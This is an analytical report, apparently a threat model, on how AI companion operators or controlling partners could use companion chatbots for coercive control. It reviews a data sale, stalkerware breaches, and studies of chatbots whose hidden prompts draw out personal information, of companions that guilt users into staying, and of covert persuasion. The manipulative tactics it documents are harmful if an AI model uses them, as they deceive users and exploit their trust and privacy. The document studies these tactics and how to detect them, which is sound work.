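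The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected its $10 million offer. The contract signed on 16 November, which Rijo (2026) analysed in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, called for a court order letting the chats move without further consent. Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about users' privacy consents expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period afterwards. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data and could resell the archive. Character.AI had also tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid, and the backer was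 Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The terms have since improved. On 2 December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million and that the deal excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults' chat histories will transfer if the court approves the sale, which it is due to consider on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and explains that the histories must move so that people can carry on with their characters. This is a fair reason, since a companion without its history would be useless to many of them, but it does not reduce the new owner's access to the chats, which a threat model has to record. Adults who object can delete their accounts before the transfer, but they will lose their companions.

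### Character creators, model suppliers and advertisers

On many services, strangers write the companions. Character.AI lets users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Brigham and colleagues found the same arrangement in 16 of the 30 apps they studied. In 13 of these, creators could describe the character in their own words instead of choosing traits from a menu. Nine had leaderboards of popular companions or creators, and three had creator programmes with perks such as a verified badge or early access to features.

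The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found published characters built around incest, bullying, coercion and self-harm, including one seeking a "perfect suicide partner" and another presented as a "government-assigned girlfriend". Such a character does not prove that its creator wants to control anyone, because some creators are writing dark fiction for adults who choose it. The danger is greater for a lonely or suicidal teenager who takes the character seriously, and many of the sites the Bureau reviewed asked for no more proof of age than a ticked box.

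Creators normally cannot read strangers' chats, so they have less use for a character that draws out secrets. But five of the apps in the survey also had direct messages or comments, and a character could in principle encourage someone to contact its creator through these, who would then see whatever that person wrote. An abuser might also publish a character and persuade a partner or former partner to talk to it. Both scenarios are inferences, and the second depends on the victim choosing that character out of a great many. An auditor could usefully check whether a creator can see who is talking to a character and whether the character can direct people off the service.

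Model suppliers have little influence over any one character but may receive the text of the chats. Jupi AI promises not to train on users' data but says its outside model providers might. EVA AI sends some of the pictures users share in chat, excluding those it classes as private, to an external service that recognises objects in them. Character.AI and Jupi AI offered age checks through outside companies that compare a face with an identity document. A breach at one of these companies could link a legal name to someone who had used the companion under a nickname.

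Advertisers and analytics companies usually learn less. In Apple's store, Character.AI reported collecting 18 types of data, more than any other app in the sample, and using six of them to track people across other companies' apps and websites. For tracking, operators most often shared the device ID, a number that lets different companies recognise the same phone. It could reveal that the phone's owner uses an app with "AI Girlfriend" in its name, but not what the owner told the companion. A suspicious partner might then learn of the app use from an advertisement for a rival app on a shared screen. No source documents that happening, but regulators have fined makers of dating and sex-toy apps for passing comparable data to third parties.

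### Breaches of stalkerware and AI services

Any company that stores the chats can suffer a breach. Stalkerware vendors, which also hold intimate records, have often protected them badly. Liu and colleagues cite a long series of breaches that exposed the data of hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of people. They then tested the security of the 14 apps, using only their own phones and accounts.

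Four apps sent at least some data over connections that an eavesdropper on the same network could exploit. One of them, TheTruthSpy, sent all its data that way, including the abuser's email address and password. It also let anyone with an account open another customer's data by changing a number in the request. The numbers had six digits and rose by one with each new phone, so an intruder could have tried them in order.

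Six apps stored victims' photos, recordings or video streams at web addresses that opened without a login. Three of them used addresses that were impractical to guess. Highstermobile built its addresses from the time of upload and a two-digit random number, which left an intruder few combinations to try. The other two combined the time with an identifier for the phone, so an intruder needed that identifier first.

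Deletion was also unreliable. Images from TheTruthSpy, Spapp and Meuspy remained available after the researchers deleted their accounts. Spyic began collecting the victim's data, including messages, during a free trial and kept it on its servers indefinitely, even if the abuser never paid.

The researchers selected these apps from a May 2022 ranking, and some may have improved since. Stalkerware vendors operate outside the official app stores, so their security may be worse than the average companion app's. But leaving files open to anyone with the link and failing to erase them on request are ordinary mistakes that any small web business can make.

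A leak in October 2026 had a similar cause. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that researchers at Cybernews found an exposed online storage bucket belonging to 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs that contained personal information and customer-support logs about sex dolls. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider accessed it. 302.ai resells access to AI models and is not a companion service, so the case is not direct evidence of how well companion operators protect their logs. It does illustrate the risk from intermediaries, since a user may trust a companion app without ever having heard of the firm that supplies its model.

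A breach at the operator can also let a controlling partner or former partner read a user's chats without access to her phone. A stranger who downloads 144,000 chat logs will probably look for passwords, card numbers or material for blackmail. A former husband would search the same files for his ex-wife's name, and he would recognise her from details that would not identify her to a stranger.

### Operator powers and the tactics they resemble

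These powers resemble the tactics survivors describe, some closely and others only loosely. The table compares what the acts do, leaving aside motive and the disputed question of whether "coercive control" can describe a company. "Documented" means a named service has used the power in the way described. "Inferred" means an operator's normal access would allow it.

In most of the documented cases, operators read private chats or pressed users to come back, stay, pay or disclose more. The evidence here for the most serious forms of covert steering, in which an operator alters a companion to change what one person believes or does, is inferential. An operator could do this with less effort than a partner and less chance of discovery, but that is weaker evidence than a documented case.

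| What the operator can do | Tactic it resembles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Read users' chats and photos | Going through a partner's phone | Documented: the developers of Seewa AI and OpenCharacter read chats |
| Promise privacy while reading the chats | Hiding the monitoring | Documented: Seewa AI |
| Contact a silent user with details from past chats | Persistent messages that exploit personal knowledge | Documented: Seewa AI's automatic emails |
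| Make the user feel guilty for leaving | Emotional pressure against ending a relationship | Documented: two apps whose companions pleaded with the user to stay |
| Reward personal disclosures | Treating disclosure as proof of trust | Documented: Linky AI and PolyBuzz, though with small rewards and no threat |
| Ration the companion or cut off access | Controlling money or contact with others | Documented: Seewa AI limits free messages to ten a day; Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s, as a safety measure |
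| Pass the record to someone else | Exposing private information | Pending: Character.AI's sale awaits court approval |
| Search the logs for one person's plans or whereabouts | Stalking | Inferred: the access is documented, this use is not |
| Alter instructions or memory so that the user doubts herself or other people | Gaslighting and isolation | Inferred from control of the system prompt and persistent memory |

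## The view that the comparison with domestic abuse goes too far

Sceptics doubt that a company becomes an abuser by reading a woman's chats, even though abusive husbands do this too. They dispute the claim in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (Alegre, 2024) that the boom in AI companions is "more akin to corporate coercive control than a tech-enabled cure for loneliness". Alegre, a human rights barrister, was struck by chatbot messages that seemed to separate users from other people. A chatbot on Character.AI told 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, who later killed himself, to "stay loyal to me" and turn away other women.

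The sceptical position described here combines separate objections, because no single writer appears to hold all of it. Some of the objections come from people who want companions regulated more strictly.

### Fear and intent

Coercive control involves a particular person's intent and the victim's fear of him, whereas the operator of an AI companion usually does not know who the user is and cannot punish her for visiting her sister.

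Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that intent to cause harm is hard to trace to the company. A language model generates replies from probabilities, so developers cannot foresee every reply. Developers also train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which spreads responsibility for the result because companion users often reward reassurance. A chatbot can therefore produce a demand for loyalty that nobody at the company planned.

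One reply is that intent matters less if the test is the effect on a person's freedom. Chang and colleagues note that partners usually describe their monitoring as love, worry or protection rather than control, so a test based on declared motives would excuse many of them. European law already looks beyond intent to some extent. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, which Teo and colleagues discuss, covers those with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

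A test based only on effects covers too much, however. A demanding job can also cut someone off from friends, and few people would call that coercive control. Intent can develop after a product is released. If a company learns that its companion's pleas stop people from leaving, and keeps the pleas for that reason, it is choosing that effect. This answers part of the objection about intent but not the one about fear, since nothing in the evidence on operators resembles a victim's fear of a violent partner.

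Intent and fear are both present when an abusive partner uses the companion. If he reads her chats or rewrites the companion's instructions, the intent is his, and she may have feared him long before she installed the app.

### Choosing a companion and leaving it

Users choose their companions, and many later give them up. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, favour strong regulation but reject the idea that users are passive or socially deficient. They point out that users typically know the companion is not a person, and that companions often complement human relationships.

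*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the service. People who had mainly wanted companionship were about as likely to have stopped as anyone else, though the heaviest users were more likely to have stayed. The other 743 people did not complete the second survey, so the share of all users surveyed who stopped using the service could be higher or lower.

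Attachment can make it hard to leave a companion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the closure of a companion app called Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes someone who had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to a companion. It also reports more posts about relationships that began unintentionally (10.2%) than about companions people had deliberately sought (6.5%), which complicates the idea that users freely choose these relationships at the outset. Some operators also pressure users to stay. Researchers found manipulative replies to goodbyes at five of the six companies they studied, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

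These findings show that leaving can hurt, but not that anyone punishes users for it. Much of the documented grief arose after the company changed or withdrew the companion, which is nearly the reverse of an abuser refusing to let a partner leave. The company still has considerable power, because it can alter, reprice or end a relationship that matters to the user. But a user who deletes Replika does not have to fear for her safety the way a survivor leaving a violent partner may.

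The objection is weakest when a partner controls the account, because the woman may not have chosen the companion and may be unable to take its history with her.

### Evidence that companions help

Sceptics can argue that if companies were subjecting users to something like domestic abuse, far fewer users would say their lives had improved. They can cite Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who collected 1,506 top-ranked posts, dated December 2024 to August 2025, from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. A language model classed 25.4% of the posts as reporting a clear net benefit, 3.0% as reporting net harm and 2.4% as mixed. The remaining posts, more than two-thirds, did not allow a judgement. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2% of posts and emotional dependency in 9.5%. When the researchers repeated the classification with a second model, the two models agreed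 only moderately.

Such posts are good evidence that people have certain experiences and describe them in certain ways. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to a companion left more energy for human friends. But the posts cannot show how common benefit is among all users, or that the companion caused it. They are the most popular posts in a community that welcomes AI relationships, and people with bad experiences may have left or never joined. The posts are even weaker evidence about covert surveillance, because users cannot report monitoring they don't know about.

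Forum samples also contain fewer first-hand accounts than their size suggests. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used language models to code 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Only 45% concerned the poster's own relationship with a bot, although Fabes's search terms favoured posts about relationships.

Experiments are better evidence of cause, and their results differ. In the week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants were less lonely after chatting with a companion than before. Loneliness also fell gradually in the control group, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises evidence that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes an experiment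 in which daily texting with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion. The peers had met briefly in person first, which may explain part of the difference.

Other research links heavier chatbot use to greater loneliness. Brigham and colleagues cite a randomised study of 981 people in which those who used a chatbot more became lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use. Zhang and colleagues found that the Character.AI users who were most engaged at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and that those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The associations were small, and the researchers measured engagement, time with people and well-being in the same survey, which makes it hard to say which came first.

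In the most recent trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than 30 services to enforce it. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, a small effect. People in that group also saw others in person more often. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Mood and general well-being did not differ significantly between the groups.

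This trial did not test companions. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. The result still helps the sceptics in one respect. If an assistant that people use mainly for practical tasks can reduce their contact with others, reduced contact alone is poor evidence that a company is isolating its users as an abuser would.

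Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 Character.AI and Replika transcripts donated by 110 adults. They left out transcripts that consisted only of role-play. Behaviours associated with emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and observable harm appeared in 10.5%. People willing to donate their chats may be unusual, and much harm would never appear in a transcript. Even so, signs of dependence were far more common than visible harm, so an auditor should not treat either as proof of the other.

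Together, the studies make it plausible that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term, but the long-term effect remains uncertain. They provide little evidence about control because none tested what happens when someone secretly reads the chats or changes what the companion says. A companion can comfort a woman while her husband reads their chats, and the comfort may lead her to confide more.

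The benefits of AI companions still matter to the choice of safeguards. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, cites preliminary evidence that companions trained for the purpose can help people recognise and disclose domestic violence. A warning that frightened survivors away from every chatbot could leave some of them without that help.

### Ordinary commercial incentives

Fraser and colleagues compare the harms of companions to pollution. Companies profit from heavy use, while users, families and public services bear much of the harm, and none of this requires malice. A sceptic can conclude that existing legal categories, such as deceptive design, misuse of personal data and defective products, already fit the problem. Lawmakers can also regulate dependence without mentioning domestic abuse. Chinese rules in force since July 2026 bar AI tools from seeking to "induce emotional dependence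 or addiction", according to TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*.

Unlike the sceptic, Fraser and colleagues argue that rules against particular risks do not limit the company's underlying power, including its capacity for "control through intimacy". They propose a general duty of care towards users. Huntington considers consumer protection and liability law relevant but insufficient, because users' attachment to the companion makes them vulnerable. She suggests that lawmakers learn from family law, which already intervenes in private relationships where an imbalance of power allows abuse. Teo and colleagues add that the law works best for harm with an identifiable moment and cause, while dependence can build up over months. They suggest the term "intimacy capitalism" for businesses that profit from such attachments.

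These are good reasons to want stronger law, but they don't depend on calling a company a coercive controller, so the label adds little when applied to operators. An auditor who uses it may also look for threats and punishment when the more likely problems are excessive access, hidden instructions and pressure to keep paying.

A different weakness of treating AI companions purely as consumer products is that the law protects the customer, who may be an abusive man paying for his partner's companion.

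### Which findings carry over

Whether a finding about domestic abuse applies to AI companions depends on what caused the behaviour it describes. If an abuser could read messages because he had legitimate access, the finding should hold for anyone with similar access, including a company. If a victim obeyed because she feared violence, the finding should hold only where someone can make the user afraid. The table applies this test to the main findings from research on partner abuse and stalkerware. "Partners" includes relatives and carers.

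| Finding | Operators | Partners | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access is enough to monitor someone | Yes | Yes | Neither needs to break any security |
| Harm lies in a pattern more than in single acts | Yes | Yes | One plea to stay, or one request to see the chats, can look harmless |
| Personal knowledge makes pressure more effective | Partly | Yes | Software can use what the user typed, but a partner also knows her daily life |
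| Firms that hold intimate records may protect them badly | Yes | No | The finding concerns companies' servers |
| Victims comply because they fear punishment | No | Yes | A company cannot retaliate in the user's home |
| Separation can increase the danger | No | Yes | A former partner may stalk or attack her |
| Counts of how many interviewees reported each tactic | No | No | Interviewees described phones and accounts, and the counts were never rates |

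A person can belong in both columns, such as a man who runs his girlfriend's companion himself. An auditor would then need to consider every finding marked "yes" in either column.

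## How well companions can extract secrets and steer people unnoticed

A man who controls his girlfriend's AI companion, or a company that controls a million companions, gains little from writing the instructions unless the companions can draw out information or change what people do. In studies, chatbots have been good at collecting personal details and prolonging conversations after users say goodbye, but poor at covertly changing political opinions. No experiment appears to have tested whether they can isolate a person from others or get her to obey, the outcomes closest to coercive control.

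Users may not realize why a companion is asking them a question. A woman may know that she has told a companion where she works without knowing that someone wrote the question into its instructions and is waiting for the answer. In other cases, a user may notice the pressure and give in anyway.

### Questions that collect personal information

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of 12 chatbots. Each chatbot combined one of four strategies with one of three freely available models: a small Mistral model and small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3. Participants could talk about whatever they liked. They thought the researchers wanted feedback on the chatbot and learned the real purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

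The four strategies were:

- Benign: the chatbot holds an ordinary conversation and has no instruction to collect anything.
- Direct: it openly asks for personal information throughout.
- User-benefit: it answers the user's request first, then asks.
- Reciprocal: it also answers and asks, but responds with empathy, tells short stories about other people's experiences and assures the user of confidentiality.

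Software then counted the pieces of personal information each participant disclosed, using 103 categories. Its results agreed well with those of a researcher who coded 60 conversations by hand (Cohen's kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The benign chatbots collected almost no personal information. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, and the reciprocal ones came in between. The strategies differed significantly overall (Kruskal–Wallis χ² = 218.96), and every pair differed at p < 0.001 except direct and user-benefit, which did not differ significantly. The choice of model mattered much less (χ² = 14.08, p < 0.001). The large Llama model collected more than the small one (p = 0.04) or the Mistral model (p < 0.001), which often stopped asking for it after the first few exchanges.

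Conversation also drew personal details from more people than a form did. More than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% of those the researchers asked to fill in their details in return for a more personalised chat.

Participants thought the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much, and rated them as greater risks to privacy. They trusted the reciprocal chatbots as much as the benign ones and found their questions just as relevant and justified. All three malicious strategies produced requests at similar rates, but the reciprocal chatbots' personal questions seemed more natural because they followed up on what people had just said. When one participant wanted advice on changing jobs, a user-benefit chatbot asked for their name and age, and the participant had to steer it back to the subject. One person said a direct chatbot made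 them feel "interrogated". Only a few participants objected to the reciprocal chatbots' manner, mainly because their stories seemed inauthentic.

People were also more honest with the reciprocal chatbots. The researchers checked some answers against the details participants had given Prolific, the website that recruited them, and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to a benign one. Zhan and colleagues therefore consider the reciprocal strategy the most effective, although it collected fewer details. But the best strategy depends on the adversary. Someone compiling millions of profiles may accept some false entries to get more data, while someone targeting one person needs true answers and must avoid alarming her.

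The experiment is good evidence that hidden instructions can increase disclosure, but weaker evidence that a companion can extract secrets. Participants most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. A husband spying on his wife already knows her age and hobbies, and would want to know whom she confides in and whether she plans to leave. The experiment did not measure how readily people disclose such things. Each participant also had only one conversation. Months of daily contact might make someone more open, or give her more chances to notice a pattern in the questions.

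The reciprocal chatbots are worrying for an auditor because they closely resemble ordinary companions, which already offer empathy, accept what users tell them and sometimes promise confidentiality. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a warm tone whether somebody has told a companion to collect information.

This takes little skill. One system prompt was enough, and several platforms let outsiders publish chatbots with their own prompts. A creator who can't see the chat logs might still receive users' answers through an outside service connected to the chatbot. Zhan and colleagues cite research showing that third parties could collect users' conversations with custom chatbots in OpenAI's store.

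### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which signals to the software that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of the longest conversations. They then examined how six popular apps responded.

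Researchers collected 200 farewells and replies from each of six apps, 1,200 in all. A language model played the user, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged the replies and classed as manipulative 59% of those from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellbeing app. The widely quoted figure of 37.4% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish; with Flourish included it would be 31.2%.

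About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss out on by leaving. In 13.4% of the manipulative replies, the companion wrote as though the user needed its permission to leave.

The audit shows what the apps' companions wrote, but not who caused them to write it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, and other users may have written some of them to be possessive. Other users' writing doesn't explain Replika's clinging replies, because each Replika user has a single companion and the researchers made a new profile for every conversation. The company may not have planned those replies, but Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid them.

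To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app, containing either a neutral reply or one of the same manipulative ones, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of both experiments.

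| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further time (average, seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

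All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The headline figure of "up to 14×" is the increase in messages after the hint, from a very low starting point. Time in the chat rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds.

Most people who kept writing after saying goodbye still wanted to leave. In 75.4% of the 250 such conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they were going. Many were being polite. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no evidence that guilt or enjoyment explained them. Anger led people to write more, often to correct or rebuke the chatbot, but did not explain why they stayed longer.

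Some tactics might lose a company customers. The pleading, the demand for an answer and the imaginary grab all made people significantly more inclined to quit, while the hint and the suggestion that they were leaving too soon did not. Participants reported their intentions about a fictional app, so the experiment does not show how many real users would quit. A participant in the earlier experiment wrote on Reddit that the chatbot brought back memories of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide to prevent a break-up.

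When asked directly, people rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, including the most effective, the hint. They recognised the hint as manipulative to some degree but did not hold it against the app. In ordinary use nobody asks, and a user might never think about it.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The tactic therefore doesn't require a longstanding bond, but the experiment didn't test people who had spent months with a companion. Pleading might work better on someone who loves the companion than on someone who met it 15 minutes ago. The evidence shows that one well-timed sentence can delay a person's departure by a minute or two, but not whether a companion could keep her at home when she had planned to see a friend.

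### What users noticed and posted

Experiments use chatbots that researchers control, but *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations people had with their own companions. It uses 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 people posted in Replika's largest Reddit community between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 of the excerpts and found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 454 (22.7%). GPT-4o coded the rest, and the share across the whole collection was 29.3%. The difference suggests GPT-4o may have flagged excerpts more readily than the researchers did, although its agreement with them was acceptable (kappa 0.66).

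The researchers sorted the harmful excerpts into six groups. Harassment and violence made up 34.3%, and relational transgressions, such as dismissing the user's feelings, made up 25.9%. The others were false information (18.7%), verbal abuse and hate (9.4%), encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm (7.4%) and privacy violations (4.1%).

Three narrower categories come closest to coercive control:

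| Category | Number of excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 639 | The chatbot tells a user to leave work early to spend time with it |
| Manipulation | 365 | It expresses jealousy about a user's human relationships, or asks for a necklace that costs in-app currency |
| Privacy violations | 424 | It seems to know a user's nickname or clothes, or claims to have used a hidden camera |

Control accounts for 6.2% of the harmful excerpts but 1.8% of all the excerpts. Replika users decide which conversations to post and probably favour the strange or upsetting ones, so neither figure measures how common control is among users. Covert steering could also be missing altogether, since a user might never notice that her companion was gently criticising her sister once a week.

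The privacy category includes messages in which a companion mentioned a hidden camera or described what the user was wearing. These messages distressed users, but they are not evidence that the app had access to a camera, because a language model can invent a camera or guess what somebody is wearing. An auditor has to check what data the app can reach instead of relying on the companion's messages.

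*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* also classifies the chatbot's role in each harm. A perpetrator starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out, while an instigator starts it and encourages the user to join in. If the user starts it, a chatbot that takes part is a facilitator, and one that encourages it or fails to discourage it is an enabler. This classification is useful for judging a conversation between two parties, but it doesn't cover a third. If a husband rewrote the companion's instructions so that it insulted his wife, the chatbot would count as the perpetrator and the husband would have no role.

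The most recent work on detection looks at the user's side of the conversation. Nguyen and colleagues studied donated transcripts that often contained signs of emotional overreliance. They had five people label 14 such behaviours, then tested whether language models could find them. Openly available models from the Gemma, Kimi and GLM families performed satisfactorily on 12 of the 14 in at least one set-up. The researchers are less sure that this would hold for behaviours that only a few participants showed.

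The behaviours appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, scattered among ordinary talk. A safety check that examines one message at a time would therefore miss many of the patterns that matter, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding when signs recur or accumulate. Their data are of little use for studying how dependence grows over months, because only 63 people's chat histories had usable dates, and half of those covered no more than two sessions.

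Detecting overreliance is also different from detecting covert steering. A woman who stops trusting her own judgement and defers to her AI companion may be lonely, or her partner may have changed the companion's instructions to undermine her. Her messages could look much the same in either case. A tool that finds the most dependent users in order to help them could also help a company or a private operator choose whom to pressure, though this is an inference with no documented case behind it.

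### Eight weeks of covert political persuasion

The best evidence against powerful covert steering comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

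Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that put people into persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into one.

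*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found that telling participants the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change the effect. Their belief still fell by an average of 9.1 points. The exception among the versions tested was a chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

Openness made little difference there, but the content of the arguments mattered a lot. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes AI's advantage over champion debaters to the amount of information it can produce quickly. A covert persuader gives up much of that advantage because it must wait for the subject to arise and keep its remarks short enough to pass as ordinary conversation. The effect in the eight-week experiment may have been small because people received little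 persuasion, rather than because they were especially able to resist hidden influence.

People do not reliably notice when a chatbot is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The model could shift belief substantially in both directions. People it led towards the conspiracy rated it as more informative, and afterwards reported more trust in AI, than people it led away. A later correction could reverse the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. A user whose husband controls the companion may receive no correction, because she has no reason to think she needs one.

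Hidden personalisation might make covert persuasion stronger. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to participants' physiological signals without telling them, and concluded that this influenced how persuasive it was. A companion doesn't need a sensor to learn when a user is upset, because the user tells it. But the experiment covered only 96 conversations, too few to outweigh an eight-week trial with thousands of participants.

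Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to AI models. This is a fair challenge to claims about mass persuasion, but it applies less to a threat aimed at one person. If a man used a companion to turn his wife against her friends, it would not affect an election, and perhaps no one outside the home would notice.

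### Why these results can all be true

Companions might get people to answer a question, stay in a chat, change a political view or change their daily lives, but success at one of these does not imply success at another.

Disclosure takes the least effort from a person because she does not have to change her mind about anything. When a sympathetic listener asks what she does for a living, answering takes a few seconds and seems harmless, while silence would feel rude. Companions can also use habits of conversation to delay a goodbye. People stay to hear what the companion was about to say, or to avoid leaving abruptly, and then most of them leave.

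A person's view on economic policy has more to reinforce it. It may fit with her other beliefs, her party and what her friends think, and she will hear people with no connection to the chatbot discuss the subject. To change her view, a few stray remarks over eight weeks would have to outweigh all of that. A whole conversation about the subject can have a lasting effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

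It is less clear how well companions can steer daily conduct. Experiments show that AI can change what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But in both cases the chatbot had a whole conversation to persuade people, and donating once is much easier than ending a friendship.

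A companion may have more influence over a user's private life than over her politics. She may hardly ever bring up economic policy but mention her sister every day, and each mention gives the companion another chance to influence her. Exposure can also be very high. The developer of OpenCharacter told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the average user spent about 30 minutes a day there and the top 1% spent three to four hours. And perhaps nobody else comments on whether she should ring her sister tonight, whereas she can hear competing views on economic policy from newspapers and friends.

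Other reasons suggest the opposite. She has known her sister for decades and can judge her without a chatbot's help. If she stops ringing, her sister can ring her and ask what is wrong. If the companion suddenly starts criticising people she loves, she may think it is broken or take offence. No one has run the experiment, so neither set of reasons deserves much confidence.

Evidence that companions are weak at covert persuasion is somewhat reassuring about operators, because an operator that wanted to change what a user does would have to rely largely on the companion. A controlling partner can act on what the companion reveals, even if it persuades the user of nothing. If a man reads that his partner plans to visit her sister on Saturday, he can start an argument on Friday night, take the car keys or turn up at the sister's house. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger against the fear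 that a company could secretly control its users than against the fear that a companion could help someone who already controls one of them.

### The missing study of isolation and obedience

No study described here has tested whether a companion can secretly get a user to see less of other people or follow instructions that serve someone else. There is, however, plenty of research on AI and influence. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes dozens of the institute's studies, with more than 80,000 participants in total. The Replika excerpts show a chatbot telling someone to leave work early, but not whether the person did. The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for 14 days measured how often they saw others, but it tested the effect of giving up AI, not the effect of hidden instructions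 in it.

Researchers could test covert steering with a harmless activity, such as taking an evening walk or ringing a relative, since trying to isolate people from their friends would be unethical. Existing companion users would consent to changes that the researchers would explain only at the end. Some companions would encourage the activity covertly, some would do so openly, and the rest would stay unchanged. After two or three months, the researchers would compare the groups' step counts or call records instead of relying on people's memories. Before explaining the changes, they would ask participants whether they had noticed any difference.

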